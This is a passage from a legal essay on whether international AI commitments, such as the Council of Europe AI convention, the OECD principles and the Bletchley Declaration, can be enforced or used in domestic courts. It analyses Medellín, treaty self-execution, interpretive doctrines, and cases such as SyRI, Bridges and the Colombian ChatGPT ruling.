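Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but thought the case was closer. He placed "undertakes to comply" between two clearer kinds of wording. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, certain decisions "shall be enforceable" in the same way as judgments of a country's highest court, which leaves little doubt that courts can enforce them directly. In a 1951 convention on plant diseases, governments "undertake to adopt the legislative, technical and administrative measures" listed in the treaty, which plainly calls for legislation.

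### Breyer's objection

Breyer, joined by Justices David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, disagreed with the majority that the treaty's text had to show it was self-executing. He argued that the lack of a sentence about self-execution proves nothing, because negotiators whose countries treat treaties as differently as Britain and the Netherlands do have no reason to agree on one. He listed 29 cases in which the Court had held or assumed that treaty clauses were self-executing, and could find only two that held otherwise, one of them *Foster*. He also pointed out that the Spanish text of Article 94 describes a present obligation, an argument from the Spanish text like the one that had succeeded in *Percheman*.

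Breyer proposed replacing the majority's approach with practical questions. Does the clause concern private rights that courts deal with every day, such as property or compensation for injury? Does it contain definite standards that judges can readily apply? Would enforcing it bring judges into conflict with the president or Congress?

The majority answered that the Senate votes on a treaty's text, and that senators could never be sure what they were approving if judges later weighed factors to decide whether the treaty had domestic effect. It denied requiring "talismanic words", but it also advised a president who wants a treaty to have domestic effect to include "language plainly providing for domestic enforceability". A cautious trial judge could well take that advice as a requirement.

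Breyer is more convincing about how treaties are written. The majority's concern for predictability has proved easy to meet without special treaty language, because the Senate can state whether it considers a treaty self-executing when it gives its consent.

The disagreement makes no difference for the most prominent AI commitment, the Shenzhen understanding about humans and military decisions. Breyer gave promises not to engage in hostilities as an example of clauses addressed to the political branches, and military matters as an example of what judges should leave alone. All nine justices would very likely have refused to enforce the understanding, even if the two presidents had signed it.

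### What the president could not do alone

President George W. Bush disagreed with the ICJ's judgment but wanted the United States to comply with it. In February 2005 he issued a memorandum stating that the country would meet its obligations "by having State courts give effect to the decision". Medellín also relied on this memorandum.

The Court held that the president cannot by himself make a non-self-executing treaty binding on American courts. Such a treaty becomes domestic law only if both houses of Congress pass legislation to implement it, though the president has many diplomatic and political ways to carry it out. By the majority's reasoning, the president's position was weaker than if there had been no treaty, because the Senate had consented on the understanding that the treaty would have no domestic effect by itself.

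The Court left room for states to comply voluntarily, and Stevens urged Texas to do so. He pointed to Oklahoma, where the governor had commuted the death sentence of another of the 51 men. Texas executed Medellín on 5 August 2008. The following January the ICJ held that the execution had violated its order to keep him alive while it considered a further request from Mexico.

Under the ruling, a president who agreed with another country on testing rules for advanced AI models could not use the agreement alone to make state courts or state agencies follow those rules. The president would need an act of Congress or an existing presidential power.

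### Who may sue

A self-executing clause is federal law that judges must apply in a case properly before them, but it lets someone sue over a breach only if it gives a private right of action. According to a footnote in *Medellín*, even agreements that directly benefit private people generally do not create private rights or a right to sue. Several appeals courts presume that they don't unless the text expressly provides otherwise.

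Earlier courts allowed private suits more readily. *International Law at a Crossroads* counts at least 22 Supreme Court cases between 1790 and 1947 that did so. In one famous treaty case from that period, Seattle had limited pawnbrokers' licences to American citizens, although a 1911 treaty allowed Japanese citizens to trade on the same terms as Americans. Asakura, a Japanese pawnbroker in the city, sued to stop it from enforcing the ordinance against him, and the Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 1924. The treaty gave the justices a fixed comparison, the terms that applied to Americans, much like the clause in the French housing case.

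Lena might not need a private right of action. Federal law already lets people who are refused Social Security disability benefits challenge the decision in federal court, so she could raise a self-executing clause there.

The standard summary of these rules is *The Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, known as the Restatement (Fourth), by the American Law Institute, a private association of judges, professors and practising lawyers. The institute's Restatements are not law, but courts often follow them. This one covers self-execution in section 310 and private enforcement in section 311 (The ALI Adviser, 2024).

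Under section 310, judges ask whether a clause's text and context are consistent with an understanding by the president and the Senate that courts would apply it directly. They consider how precise and obligatory the clause is, and whether it was designed to take effect at once or depends on further measures. There is no general presumption for or against self-execution. If the Senate specified in its resolution of consent whether the clause is self-executing, courts follow that specification. Under section 311, a self-executing clause may give people a right to sue or a particular remedy, but does not do so automatically.

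Schaefer (2024), in *Self-Executing International Agreements and Private Rights of Action*, regards these sections as a significant advance but argues that judges should also ask whether the agreement has its own international enforcement system and whether courts in other countries apply the clause directly. Both questions would probably hurt a claim under the AI convention, because its parties have a conference where they can raise problems with each other, and British and Norwegian judges could not apply its clauses without a statute.

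### When the Senate decides in advance

According to Mulligan's *International Law and Agreements* (2023), the Senate often attaches conditions when it consents to a treaty, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. These conditions can include a declaration about whether the treaty is self-executing. When the Senate consented to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it declared that Articles 1 to 27, which contain every right in the covenant, "are not self-executing".

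The Supreme Court gave effect to that declaration in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). In 1990, Mexicans working for the US Drug Enforcement Administration abducted Humberto Álvarez Machaín, a doctor whom American officials suspected of helping to torture one of their agents, and flew him to Texas. The trial judge acquitted him, and he sued over the abduction, mainly under the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue in federal court over certain breaches of international law. He argued that the covenant prohibits arbitrary detention. The Court replied that the covenant binds the United States internationally but creates no obligations that federal courts can enforce, because the country ratified it on the express understanding that it was not self-executing.

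Álvarez also cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. The Court answered that the declaration does not impose legal obligations by itself. A claimant who relied on the Bletchley Declaration or the OECD's principles on AI would get the same answer.

Some scholars doubt that the Senate can declare a treaty non-self-executing. Ramsey's *A Textual Approach to Treaty Non-Self-Execution* (2015) accepts that a treaty's own words can leave its execution to the legislature, but argues that what the president and senators intended among themselves cannot override the constitutional command that judges "shall be bound" by treaties. Just Security's *Non-Self-Executing Treaties in the Draft Restatement of Foreign Relations Law* (2015) distinguishes five possible meanings of such a declaration, of which two are clearly constitutional, one probably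 is, and two probably are not. An appeals court in Washington took a similar view in 1957, when it held that a Senate condition on a treaty with Canada about the Niagara River was not part of the treaty because it concerned only domestic matters. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside because the case had become moot, and courts have consistently followed the Senate since then.

Since *Medellín*, the Senate has usually stated whether it considers a treaty self-executing when it consents to it. The draft resolution for the UN disability convention, the treaty closest to Lena's situation, included a declaration that the convention was not self-executing. In December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 in favour, five votes short of the required two thirds. Even with those five votes, Lena could not have used the convention in court.

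### A clause that speaks to courts

For older treaties, judges still have to work from the text. The best recent example is a hurricane insurance dispute involving the 1958 New York Convention, under which countries recognise each other's arbitration agreements and awards. Article II(3) is addressed to "the court of a Contracting State", which must send the parties to arbitration if one of them asks, unless it finds their agreement is void or cannot be carried out.

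Because of the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, the outcome of some insurance cases depends on whether Article II(3) of the New York Convention is self-executing. Under the act, a state's insurance law prevails over an "Act of Congress" that does not specifically relate to insurance. Louisiana generally does not allow arbitration clauses in insurance policies. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Second Circuit Finds Provision of New York Convention Self-Executing*, Louisiana's rule prevails if Article II(3) needs a federal statute to take effect. If the article is self-executing, it applies as a treaty rather than an act of Congress, and the insurer gets arbitration.

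The Second Circuit, in New York, held in 1995 that the convention was not self-executing, because Congress had passed a statute to implement it. In 2009 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Louisiana, assumed the same but reached the opposite outcome, letting the insurers arbitrate. According to Policyholder Pulse, the court reasoned that Congress had not meant the words "Act of Congress" to cover a treaty it had implemented. The Ninth Circuit held in 2021 that Article II(3) is self-executing, and the First Circuit, in Boston, agreed in 2023.

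In 2025, the Second Circuit held in *Certain Underwriters at Lloyds, London v. 3131 Veterans Blvd LLC* that *Medellín* had superseded its 1995 ruling. The court no longer treated Congress's passage of an implementing statute as decisive and looked instead to the treaty's text. Article II(3) is a command that courts can obey without anyone else acting first.

So *Medellín* made this claim easier, although it made most treaty claims harder. It also shows that "shall" is a poor guide, although the majority noticed that the word was missing from Article 94. The treaty in *Foster* said that land grants "shall be ratified", and the claimants lost because Congress was supposed to ratify them. An American judge would look at who has to act. If an AI treaty required courts to annul any refusal of benefits that no official had reviewed, it would have a good chance of being self-executing unless the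 Senate declared otherwise. If it required governments to ensure that officials review refusals, it would not.

### The forms an American AI deal could take

In American usage, a "treaty" is only an agreement that the Senate approves by a two-thirds vote, and the United States makes most of its international commitments in other ways. Mulligan distinguishes treaties from executive agreements, which bind the country without that vote, and from non-binding instruments. These three types of commitment have very different effects in court.

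| Form | Who has to agree | What a judge can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty with self-executing clauses | President and two thirds of the senators voting | Apply it like a federal statute, above state law |
| Treaty declared not self-executing | President and two thirds of the senators voting | Apply only the implementing law, if Congress passes one |
| Executive agreement approved by Congress | President and a majority in both houses | Apply it as far as the approving statute allows |
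| Executive agreement made by the president alone | President | Seldom anything, except mainly in settlements of claims with foreign governments |
| Memorandum or joint statement | The officials who sign it | Nothing directly |

Even a treaty with self-executing clauses would give Lena less security than a Dutch claimant has, because a later federal statute overrides a treaty in American courts, as it does in German ones.

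Even if Congress passes an implementing law, judges may interpret it narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had charged a woman under the statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention for spreading irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of her husband's lover. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly meant the statute to reach such a local crime, which state law normally covers. Courts could likewise read a broadly worded federal AI statute narrowly where it affects benefits agencies, police forces and schools, which are mostly state or local bodies.

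When Congress approves an executive agreement, it can also bar private parties from relying on it in court. The 2020 trade agreement with Mexico and Canada prohibits each country from requiring a company from one of the others to hand over its source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of selling the software there. This rule is more definite than almost anything in the AI convention, but the approving statute allows only the United States government to sue or defend a case on the basis of the agreement. A Canadian AI company that thought a state law broke the rule could complain to its own government or to federal officials, but it could not use the agreement in an American court.

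Courts give effect to deals that the president makes alone mainly in one long-established area, the settlement of claims against foreign governments. The Supreme Court upheld such a settlement after the Iran hostage crisis. In *Garamendi* (2003) it went further and struck down a California statute that required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Nazi period. The Court found that the statute interfered with the president's agreement with Germany on compensation for Holocaust victims. In *Medellín*, the Court later described these cases as a narrow exception.

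AI companies may still find *Garamendi* useful. If a president agreed on common AI standards with another government, a developer could argue that a stricter state law interfered with the president's foreign policy. The developer's chances would be uncertain after *Medellín*, but better than Lena's, because she would be claiming a positive right under the agreement, and courts have hardly ever found one in a deal a president made alone.

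The technology agreements of 2025 are weaker still because they are non-binding memoranda. They include the Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain and its counterparts with Japan and South Korea, signed that October. According to Mulligan, non-binding instruments do not change existing law, although they can carry considerable political weight. In December 2025, newspapers reported that Washington had suspended work on the British deal over trade disagreements. Britain could protest, but no court could have ordered the United States to resume work.

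Federal law requires the State Department to report executive agreements to Congress, including oral ones, which officials must put into writing. Since 2023 the department has also had to report the more significant non-binding instruments. If American officials regarded the Shenzhen understanding as a binding agreement, they would have to produce a text of it, and a lawyer who wanted to rely on the understanding would look for that text first.

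### The United States and the AI convention

The United States helped negotiate the AI convention as an observer at the Council of Europe and signed it under President Joe Biden on the day it opened for signature in 2024. It has not ratified the convention, and neither Biden nor President Donald Trump is reported to have asked the Senate for consent. The Trump administration has been hostile to this kind of project. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

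The US signature on the convention gives American judges nothing to apply. At most, it creates a limited duty not to defeat the convention's purpose, and the government can end that duty by sending a letter, as it did in 2002 with the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court.

A later president might be able to join the AI convention without the Senate's consent. In 2013 the United States joined a UN convention on mercury pollution as an executive agreement, on the basis that existing law was enough to carry it out. An administration could make the same argument about the AI convention, because Article 1 lets parties "adopt or maintain" measures. But if existing law is enough, the convention gives Lena no new right to enforce in court.

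If the convention went to the Senate, senators would almost certainly declare that it is not self-executing. The convention allows only one reservation, but this declaration would not count as one, since it concerns the role of American courts and does not change the country's duties to the other parties. Most clauses would probably not be self-executing even without a declaration. The general duty in Article 1 is very close to the wording on plant diseases that Stevens gave as an example of a clause that calls for legislation.

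The convention permits only one reservation, which is for countries with federal systems. A country that makes it must apply the convention to its central government. Where its constituent states have jurisdiction and the constitution does not oblige them to legislate, the country only has to inform them of the relevant provisions and encourage them to act. If the United States made this reservation and Lena's benefit came from a state programme, it could comply by sending her governor that information and encouragement.

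## Using a commitment to interpret law and review government decisions

Most international promises about AI would fail the tests for direct enforcement because they are too vague, not binding or not enacted in national law. A claimant can still use such a promise to support an argument about the meaning of a statute, the content of a constitutional right or the quality of an official's reasoning. The court then decides the case under national law, and the promise only affects how the judge interprets that law.

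### Choosing between two meanings of a statute

American judges have followed a rule of consistent interpretation since 1804. During an undeclared naval conflict with France, a US Navy captain had seized the schooner *Charming Betsy* because he suspected its owner of breaking an American ban on trade with French territory. The owner was born in Connecticut but had become a subject of neutral Denmark. Chief Justice Marshall held that the ban did not cover him, because an act of Congress "ought never to be construed to violate the law of nations" if another reading is possible.

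The rule can apply even to an agreement the Senate never approved. In *Weinberger v. Rossi* (1982), American citizens had lost their jobs at a naval base in the Philippines because an executive agreement gave Filipinos preference. A statute prohibited such discrimination unless a "treaty" permitted it. The Supreme Court interpreted "treaty" to include executive agreements, partly to avoid putting the United States in breach of its agreement with the Philippines, so the preference stood.

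But the rule is weak in purely domestic disputes. In 2010 an appeals court rejected a claim by federal prisoners that their very low wages breached international standards. The judges held that the rule applies only in a limited range of cases, and saw no reason to think prisoners' wages would cause a diplomatic dispute. A disability benefit would not cause one either. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, argued in 2006 that the rule should not cover non-self-executing treaties at all, since they have no force in American courts.

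The EU's version is stronger. The Court of Justice held in 1996 that EU legislation must, as far as possible, be interpreted consistently with the agreements the EU has concluded, because those agreements rank above it. *HK Danmark* (2013) illustrates this with the UN disability convention, which did not help Wolfgang Glatzel a year later. Two Danish women had lost their jobs after long absences with back pain and whiplash, under a rule that let employers dismiss people on short notice after 120 days of paid sick leave. An EU directive prohibited disability discrimination but did not define disability, and in 2006 the Court had distinguished sharply between disability and sickness. By 2013 the EU had joined the convention, and the Court used the convention's broader description of disability to hold that a long-term illness can count as a disability. The Danish judges still had to decide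 whether each woman met the definition.

Lena could make a similar argument about Article 86 of the AI Act, which does not specify how much a "clear and meaningful" explanation must tell her. The AI convention's article on remedies refers to information "sufficient for the affected persons to contest" a decision. Once the convention is in force, a judge could hold that an explanation is not meaningful if Lena cannot use it to argue her appeal. But the judge could not use the convention to rewrite clear wording, as the *KaiKai* ruling on design registrations showed.

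A non-binding text can influence interpretation too, if the legislature has borrowed from it. The definition of an AI system in the AI Act closely follows the OECD's, and a recital explains that the drafters wanted it to match the work of international organisations. If an agency claimed that its scoring tool was ordinary software and not AI, a judge would have good reason to consult what the OECD has published about its definition. (The Court of Justice held in *Grimaldi* (1989) that national judges must take account of the EU's own recommendations, but that duty does not extend to the OECD's.)

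British judges presume that Parliament does not mean to break the country's treaties, including treaties it has never enacted, but only when a statute is ambiguous. In *Brind* (1991) journalists challenged a government ban on broadcasting the voices of people who spoke for Sinn Féin and other Northern Irish organisations. A statute let the Home Secretary forbid broadcasters to transmit any matter he specified. The journalists argued that he had to use this power consistently with the European Convention on Human Rights, which Parliament had not yet enacted. The House of Lords disagreed because the power, though wide, was not ambiguous.

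The distinction matters for AI because officials usually adopt AI systems under wide powers. A ratified AI convention could help a judge interpret a British statute that required "adequate reasons". But if the statute merely authorised Lena's agency to decide claims "by such means as it thinks fit", the judge would probably find no ambiguity to resolve. The presumption does not apply to summit declarations, because it concerns legal obligations.

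### Filling a gap in the law

The Supreme Court of India has gone much further than interpreting law. In 1992 several men raped Bhanwari Devi, a social worker in Rajasthan, after she tried to stop a child marriage as part of her job. Women's groups asked the court to protect women at work more generally. India had no statute on sexual harassment in the workplace, but it had ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women in 1993.

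In *Vishaka v. State of Rajasthan* (1997), the court started from the constitutional rights to equality, to life with dignity and to practise an occupation. It held that judges may use a treaty to work out what such rights require if the treaty is consistent with them and domestic law leaves a gap. It then wrote rules requiring each employer to prohibit harassment and set up a complaints committee. A woman had to head the committee, at least half its members had to be women, and it had to involve an outside organisation or expert. The rules were binding until Parliament legislated, which it did in 2013.

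The judges also relied on texts weaker than the treaty. Their definition of harassment closely follows a non-binding general recommendation by the committee that monitors the convention, and they cited commitments that India had made at the 1995 UN conference on women in Beijing. An Indian petitioner harmed by an automated benefits system could try using UNESCO's recommendation on AI in the same way, to interpret the constitutional right to privacy, which the court recognised in 2017.

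The petitioner would need a gap in the legislation, a constitutional right that could fill it, and a court willing to write regulations, which few courts outside South Asia would do. It also mattered in *Vishaka* that the government's lawyer agreed to the guidelines before the court issued them. A government that was buying the AI system in question might not agree. Even with that agreement, many employers ignored the guidelines, and in 2012 the court had to order the authorities again to carry them out.

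### Limits on officials' discretion

In 1995 the High Court of Australia allowed an unenacted treaty to affect an individual government decision. Ah Hin Teoh, a Malaysian, lived in Australia with his wife and seven children. The authorities refused him permanent residence because of a heroin conviction, so he faced deportation. Australia had ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration", but parliament had not enacted it.

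A majority held in *Teoh* that ratification is a positive statement to the world and to Australians that officials will act in line with the treaty, so people may legitimately expect them to. Officials could still depart from the treaty, but they first had to warn the person affected and let them argue against the departure. If that rule covered the AI convention, an Australian agency that wanted to rely on a score nobody had checked would have to tell Lena so and listen to her objections, but it could still refuse her.

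Within five weeks of *Teoh*, Australia's foreign minister and attorney-general issued a joint statement that ratifying a treaty should not give anyone a legitimate expectation, and a later government repeated it in 1997. Three bills to reverse *Teoh* lapsed, although South Australia passed its own. Several High Court justices criticised the reasoning in *Teoh* in a 2003 case, and in 2015 three justices called the idea of legitimate expectation unnecessary and unhelpful. The High Court has not formally overruled *Teoh*, but relying on it in Australia is risky.

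The Canadian counterpart has lasted better. Mavis Baker came from Jamaica as a visitor in 1981, spent years as a live-in domestic worker and had four children in Canada. When the government ordered her to leave, she asked for an exemption on humanitarian and compassionate grounds. An immigration officer refused, and his notes contained hostile remarks about her and her children.

The Supreme Court of Canada set the refusal aside in *Baker* (1999). Canada had ratified the children's convention without enacting it, so the court could not apply it directly. But the majority held that the values in international human rights law can help judges interpret a statute and assess whether a decision was reasonable. The officer's decision was unreasonable because he had given so little attention to the children's interests. The notes also gave an impression of bias, which was enough on its own to set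 the decision aside, so Baker would have won without the convention.

*Baker* suits a case like Lena's better than *Teoh* does, because it concerns how an official weighs the facts. She could argue that a caseworker who looked at little besides the score had not reasonably considered her circumstances. The AI convention's clauses on oversight could support that argument. At best, the court would send her application to another official to reconsider.

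A non-binding text would count for less in Canada. In 2020 a majority of the Supreme Court held that international sources may support an interpretation of the constitution but do not determine it, and that non-binding sources carry less weight than treaties Canada has ratified. The case was about whether the constitution protects companies from cruel punishment, but lower courts could easily take the same view of the OECD's principles in an ordinary review of a benefits decision.

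### When a government claims to have complied

Governments often say that a decision respects their international commitments, even when no law requires them to consider those commitments. In *Launder* (1997), an extradition case, the House of Lords accepted that a court could examine such a claim. If a minister considers a treaty but misunderstands it, the decision may rest on a legal mistake, even if the treaty is not part of British law.

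Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, used this argument to challenge the British government's decision to provide $1.15 billion in export finance for a liquefied natural gas project in Mozambique. The government had concluded that the funding was aligned with Britain's obligations under the Paris Agreement. One aim of the agreement, set out in Article 2(1)(c), is to make flows of finance consistent with low-emission development (Administrative Law Matters, *Is it Tenable?*). The two High Court judges who heard the case disagreed, so the claim failed, and the group appealed.

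According to the official summary of its judgment, the Court of Appeal (2023) treated the Paris Agreement as an unincorporated treaty that creates no obligations in domestic law. It accepted that alignment with the agreement was justiciable, but asked only whether the decision-makers had adopted a "tenable" view of the agreement. It also noted that the agreement was one of a range of factors they had chosen to consider. Freshfields' *Friends of the Earth v UKEF*, a law firm's commentary, reports that the judges were unanimous and places the ruling in a series of British cases in which courts declined to find high-emission projects unlawful.

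A view is tenable if one can reasonably defend it, even if the judge would interpret the treaty differently. This standard makes vague wording even more useful to a government. If Britain ratified the AI convention and a minister declared that an agency's system met "adequate transparency and oversight requirements", a claimant would have to show that no reasonable reading of "adequate" could support the minister. A claimant would have a better chance with a precise clause. If the treaty required someone to review each automated refusal, a minister could hardly hold a tenable view that no review was needed.

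An official can also avoid the problem by making clear that they would have made the same decision regardless of the treaty. In *Corner House* (2008), Britain's Serious Fraud Office had stopped investigating bribery in arms sales to Saudi Arabia after the Saudis threatened to end cooperation against terrorism. Its director claimed that this complied with an OECD convention on bribery. The House of Lords did not have to decide whether he was right, because it accepted that he would have stopped the investigation anyway.

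### Arms exports: the *Al-Haq* case

The same type of argument failed in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (Court of Appeal, 2025), a case about British parts for F-35 fighter aircraft. British arms exports need a licence, and ministers have published criteria for granting one. Under the first criterion, the government will not grant a licence if doing so would be inconsistent with Britain's obligations, including those under the Arms Trade Treaty.

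On 2 September 2024 the business secretary suspended licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza. The High Court (2025) recorded that he did so because the government had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with international humanitarian law. He made an exception for F-35 components that go into a shared international pool of spare parts, on advice that suspending those licences would disrupt the whole F-35 programme and damage international security. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exception.

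Parliament had not incorporated the treaty clauses Al-Haq relied on, so Al-Haq needed what the judges called a "domestic foothold", meaning something in British law that entitles a court to consider the treaty. Al-Haq pointed to the licensing criteria and to the minister's statement that the exception complied with international law. On 30 June 2025 the High Court refused permission for the claim on every ground. It held that the treaty questions were not justiciable, because they concerned national security and foreign relations, and that a government does not make its international obligations justiciable by announcing that it complies with them. The court distinguished earlier cases in which claimants had found a foothold, because those cases concerned individual rights under treaties that Parliament was already certain to incorporate.

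The High Court also found that the minister had not applied the criteria to the F-35 parts. He had openly treated them as an exceptional case outside the policy, as the policy allowed.

Because of that finding, the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal on 12 November 2025. It reasoned that even if the High Court had been wrong about justiciability, there was no policy decision left through which a court could examine the treaties. It declined to decide whether the tenable-view standard was correct, calling the question academic in this case. It added that lawyers should not normally cite its judgment unless it contains a statement of principle they cannot find elsewhere.

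*Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports* (2025), by the legal campaign group GLAN, describes the outcome as a "shocking accountability gap" and reports that the Court of Appeal found the matter not justiciable. This slightly overstates the ruling, because the High Court reached that conclusion and the Court of Appeal left the question open. But it is right that, in practice, the government could assure the public that it respected the treaties without any judge examining whether that was true.

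Lena's case is easier in one respect, because a benefits refusal does not involve defence or foreign policy. The High Court linked the tenable-view standard to contentious questions of international law where a ruling would interfere with foreign relations, so a judge might examine a benefits agency's reading of the AI convention more closely. She would have a stronger case if the agency had published a policy promising, for example, to follow the OECD's principles and explain every AI-assisted refusal. British courts generally hold public bodies to their published policies unless there is a good reason to depart from them, and they would enforce the promise as domestic policy, whatever the principles' status in international law. After *Al-Haq*, the agency's lawyers would probably advise it to reserve a right to make exceptions.

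### What courts have done with AI texts

Colombia's Constitutional Court has used international AI texts more extensively than the British cases would suggest. In one case, a mother had asked a health insurer to exempt her young autistic son from charges for his therapies and to pay for his transport. In January 2023 the appeal judge asked ChatGPT four questions, including whether the claim should succeed, and copied the answers into his judgment. The Constitutional Court took up the case partly to decide whether the judge or ChatGPT had made the ruling.

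The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) found no breach of due process. The appeal judge had identified the law, found the relevant precedent and reached his decision before consulting ChatGPT. He had not been transparent enough about how he used it, but he had not entered the child's personal data. The court asked ChatGPT the same questions more than a year later and got different answers.

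The judgment surveys international texts at length, covering the OECD recommendation, which Colombia endorsed in May 2019, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, and a toolkit on AI and the rule of law that UNESCO published for judges in 2023. The court acknowledged that the OECD text is not binding but argued that soft law is useful because AI changes faster than legislatures can act. It added that putting the principles into effect takes binding rules, and warned against importing foreign rules that might not suit Colombia.

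The court then set out twelve criteria for judges who use AI, several of which resemble the principles it had surveyed. For example, the transparency criterion requires judges to disclose their use of AI clearly enough for the parties to contest it, and the OECD text also links transparency to people's ability to challenge a result. The court gave the body that administers the courts four months to issue guidelines based on the judgment, and extended the ruling beyond the parties to the case.

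UNESCO's *AI in the Courtroom* (2024) calls the decision groundbreaking and emphasises that it cites UNESCO's tools. The OECD and UNESCO texts probably influenced the criteria, but the ruling's legal force comes from Colombia's constitution. Article 29 guarantees trial by a competent judge, and the court concluded that the judge must be human. If Colombia had never endorsed the texts, the court could have reached the same decision on due process and very likely written similar criteria.

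The international texts kept their influence after the ruling. The Superior Council of the Judiciary, which received the order, formed an alliance with UNESCO in October 2024 and compared its draft with guidelines for courts that UNESCO was still writing. That December, it adopted official guidelines for Colombian judges that draw on the unfinished UNESCO text, which no legislature had debated.

In a later ruling, *Sentencia T-067/25* (2025), the Corte Constitucional enforced transparency through a domestic statute. It held that the authorities had violated the right of access to public information by refusing to release the source code of CoronApp, a public health app. They had not proved that disclosure would cause the kind of harm that justifies secrecy under the country's 2014 transparency law. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice (2026) highlights the ruling for its emphasis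 on algorithmic transparency. The judgment is probably more useful than the one on ChatGPT to anyone who wants a government algorithm disclosed, because the claimant won access to the code.

Both rulings come from the same country. It is unclear whether any court has relied on the AI convention, which opened for signature a month after the ChatGPT ruling. A judge could cite it before it enters into force, but only as a sign of what governments consider good practice.

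### Is this enforcement by the back door?

Some judges think these methods let courts enforce what legislatures chose not to enact. In *Baker*, Justice Iacobucci agreed that Ms Baker should win but objected that the majority's use of the children's convention let her "achieve indirectly what cannot be achieved directly". Chief Justice Ngcobo made the same objection in the South African case about the anti-corruption unit.

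The objection is weakest where a statute's words allow two meanings. The judge has to choose one, and a treaty the country has ratified seems a better guide than the judge's private opinion. A legislature that dislikes the result can amend the statute. Similarly, *Teoh* and *Baker* did not oblige officials to reach a particular decision.

The objection has more force against *Vishaka*, because the court imposed new duties on private employers. Parliament could have replaced the rules at any time, but it took sixteen years to act, and until then judges had effectively legislated. In Australia, parliamentary inaction worked in the executive's favour. Parliament never passed any of the bills against *Teoh*, but a ministerial press statement achieved much of what they were meant to do.

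It also matters whether the legislature has already decided the question. Colombia's congress had passed no law on judges' use of AI, and the court's criteria mostly concerned how courts should do their own work. But the EU's legislature deliberately postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, and a judge who used the AI convention to apply them early would be overruling that decision.

The democratic case against judicial use is stronger for summit declarations than for treaties, because ministers usually issue declarations without a vote in parliament. If a court treated the Bletchley Declaration as a source of duties, ministers could change the law without parliament, which the British rule on unenacted treaties exists to prevent. Judges can avoid this by using a declaration only to interpret an existing right or statute, as the Colombian court did.

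But there is also a democratic concern if courts can never check a government's claim that it keeps its international promises, because ministers can then take credit for commitments that do not constrain them. The tenable-view standard is a compromise between the two concerns, though most AI commitments are so loosely worded that a court applying it is unlikely to rule against a government.

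## Suing under human rights treaties and constitutions instead

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees everyone respect for "his private and family life, his home and his correspondence". "Respect" is as vague as anything in the AI convention, yet European judges regularly decide cases under Article 8, so vague wording cannot be the only reason AI commitments are hard to enforce. A person like Lena will often do better to sue under a human right and use the AI texts only to help interpret it.

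Article 8 makes clear who holds the right, because it begins with "everyone" rather than "Each Party shall". It also lets a public authority interfere with private life only in accordance with the law, and only where necessary in a democratic society for a listed purpose, such as public safety or the country's economic well-being. A judge can therefore start from something an authority did and ask whether it had a proper legal basis and went further than its purpose justified, without working out everything that respect for private life might demand.

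The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has spent more than sixty years deciding what the European Convention on Human Rights requires in particular cases. It ruled on telephone tapping in 1984, on fumes from a waste treatment plant beside a family's home in 1994, and on police files holding the DNA of people who had never been convicted in 2008. National judges have good reason to follow these rulings, since a claimant who loses in their courts can complain to Strasbourg. Similar case law on the AI convention could come only from national courts, which would first have to agree to apply it.

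### AI systems and the right to private life

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for fraud involving benefits, allowances and taxes. Municipalities, the tax administration and benefits agencies pooled their data, and software compared the combined files with risk indicators. Each indicator that matched a person added points. If the total passed a cut-off and a human check did not rule the person out, the ministry issued a report marking them as worth investigating. The ministry kept the indicators secret and told people about a report only if they asked.

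In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance, though it accepted that fraud was costly, that fighting it was a legitimate purpose, and that the state could link files and use risk profiles to do so. Nobody outside the government, including the judges, could check the risk model. People would struggle to defend themselves against a report without knowing what had triggered it. The government had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and the court could not tell whether the model singled people out for low income or an immigrant background. The judges also found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that SyRI could not process, and no independent body reviewed a project before it started.

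Article 8 does not mention transparency or algorithms. The court decided what a fair balance required by using principles from EU data protection law, which say that authorities should be transparent, collect data for a defined purpose and collect no more than they need. Judges could use the AI convention or the OECD's principles in the same way, although the data protection rules carried extra weight because they were already binding law.

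The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect on the claimants and the people they represented. It refused to order the government to publish the risk models or destroy the data. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI. However, a newer statute, in force since March 2025, again lets certain groups of public bodies pool data to look for fraud and crime. Lena could argue that her agency's use of scores is harsher than SyRI was, because a SyRI report only started an investigation, whereas her score led to a refusal.

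British judges apply Article 8 through the Human Rights Act. South Wales Police piloted live facial recognition, using software to compare faces on a camera feed with a watchlist. According to New Law Journal's *Surveillance technology unlawful* (2020), the police scanned Ed Bridges while he shopped in Cardiff and again at a protest against the arms trade. The software deleted images that matched nobody on the list. Bridges challenged the pilot's lawfulness, and the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) (Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020)).

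The judges ruled against the police mainly because the scanning was not "in accordance with the law", as Tomlinson (2020) explains in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales*. The rules left officers too free to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also carried out an inadequate data protection assessment and breached its equality duty by failing to check whether the software worked less well for some races or for one sex, though the judges did not find that it did. They rejected Bridges's argument that scanning him was disproportionate, so the police could start again once they had better rules.

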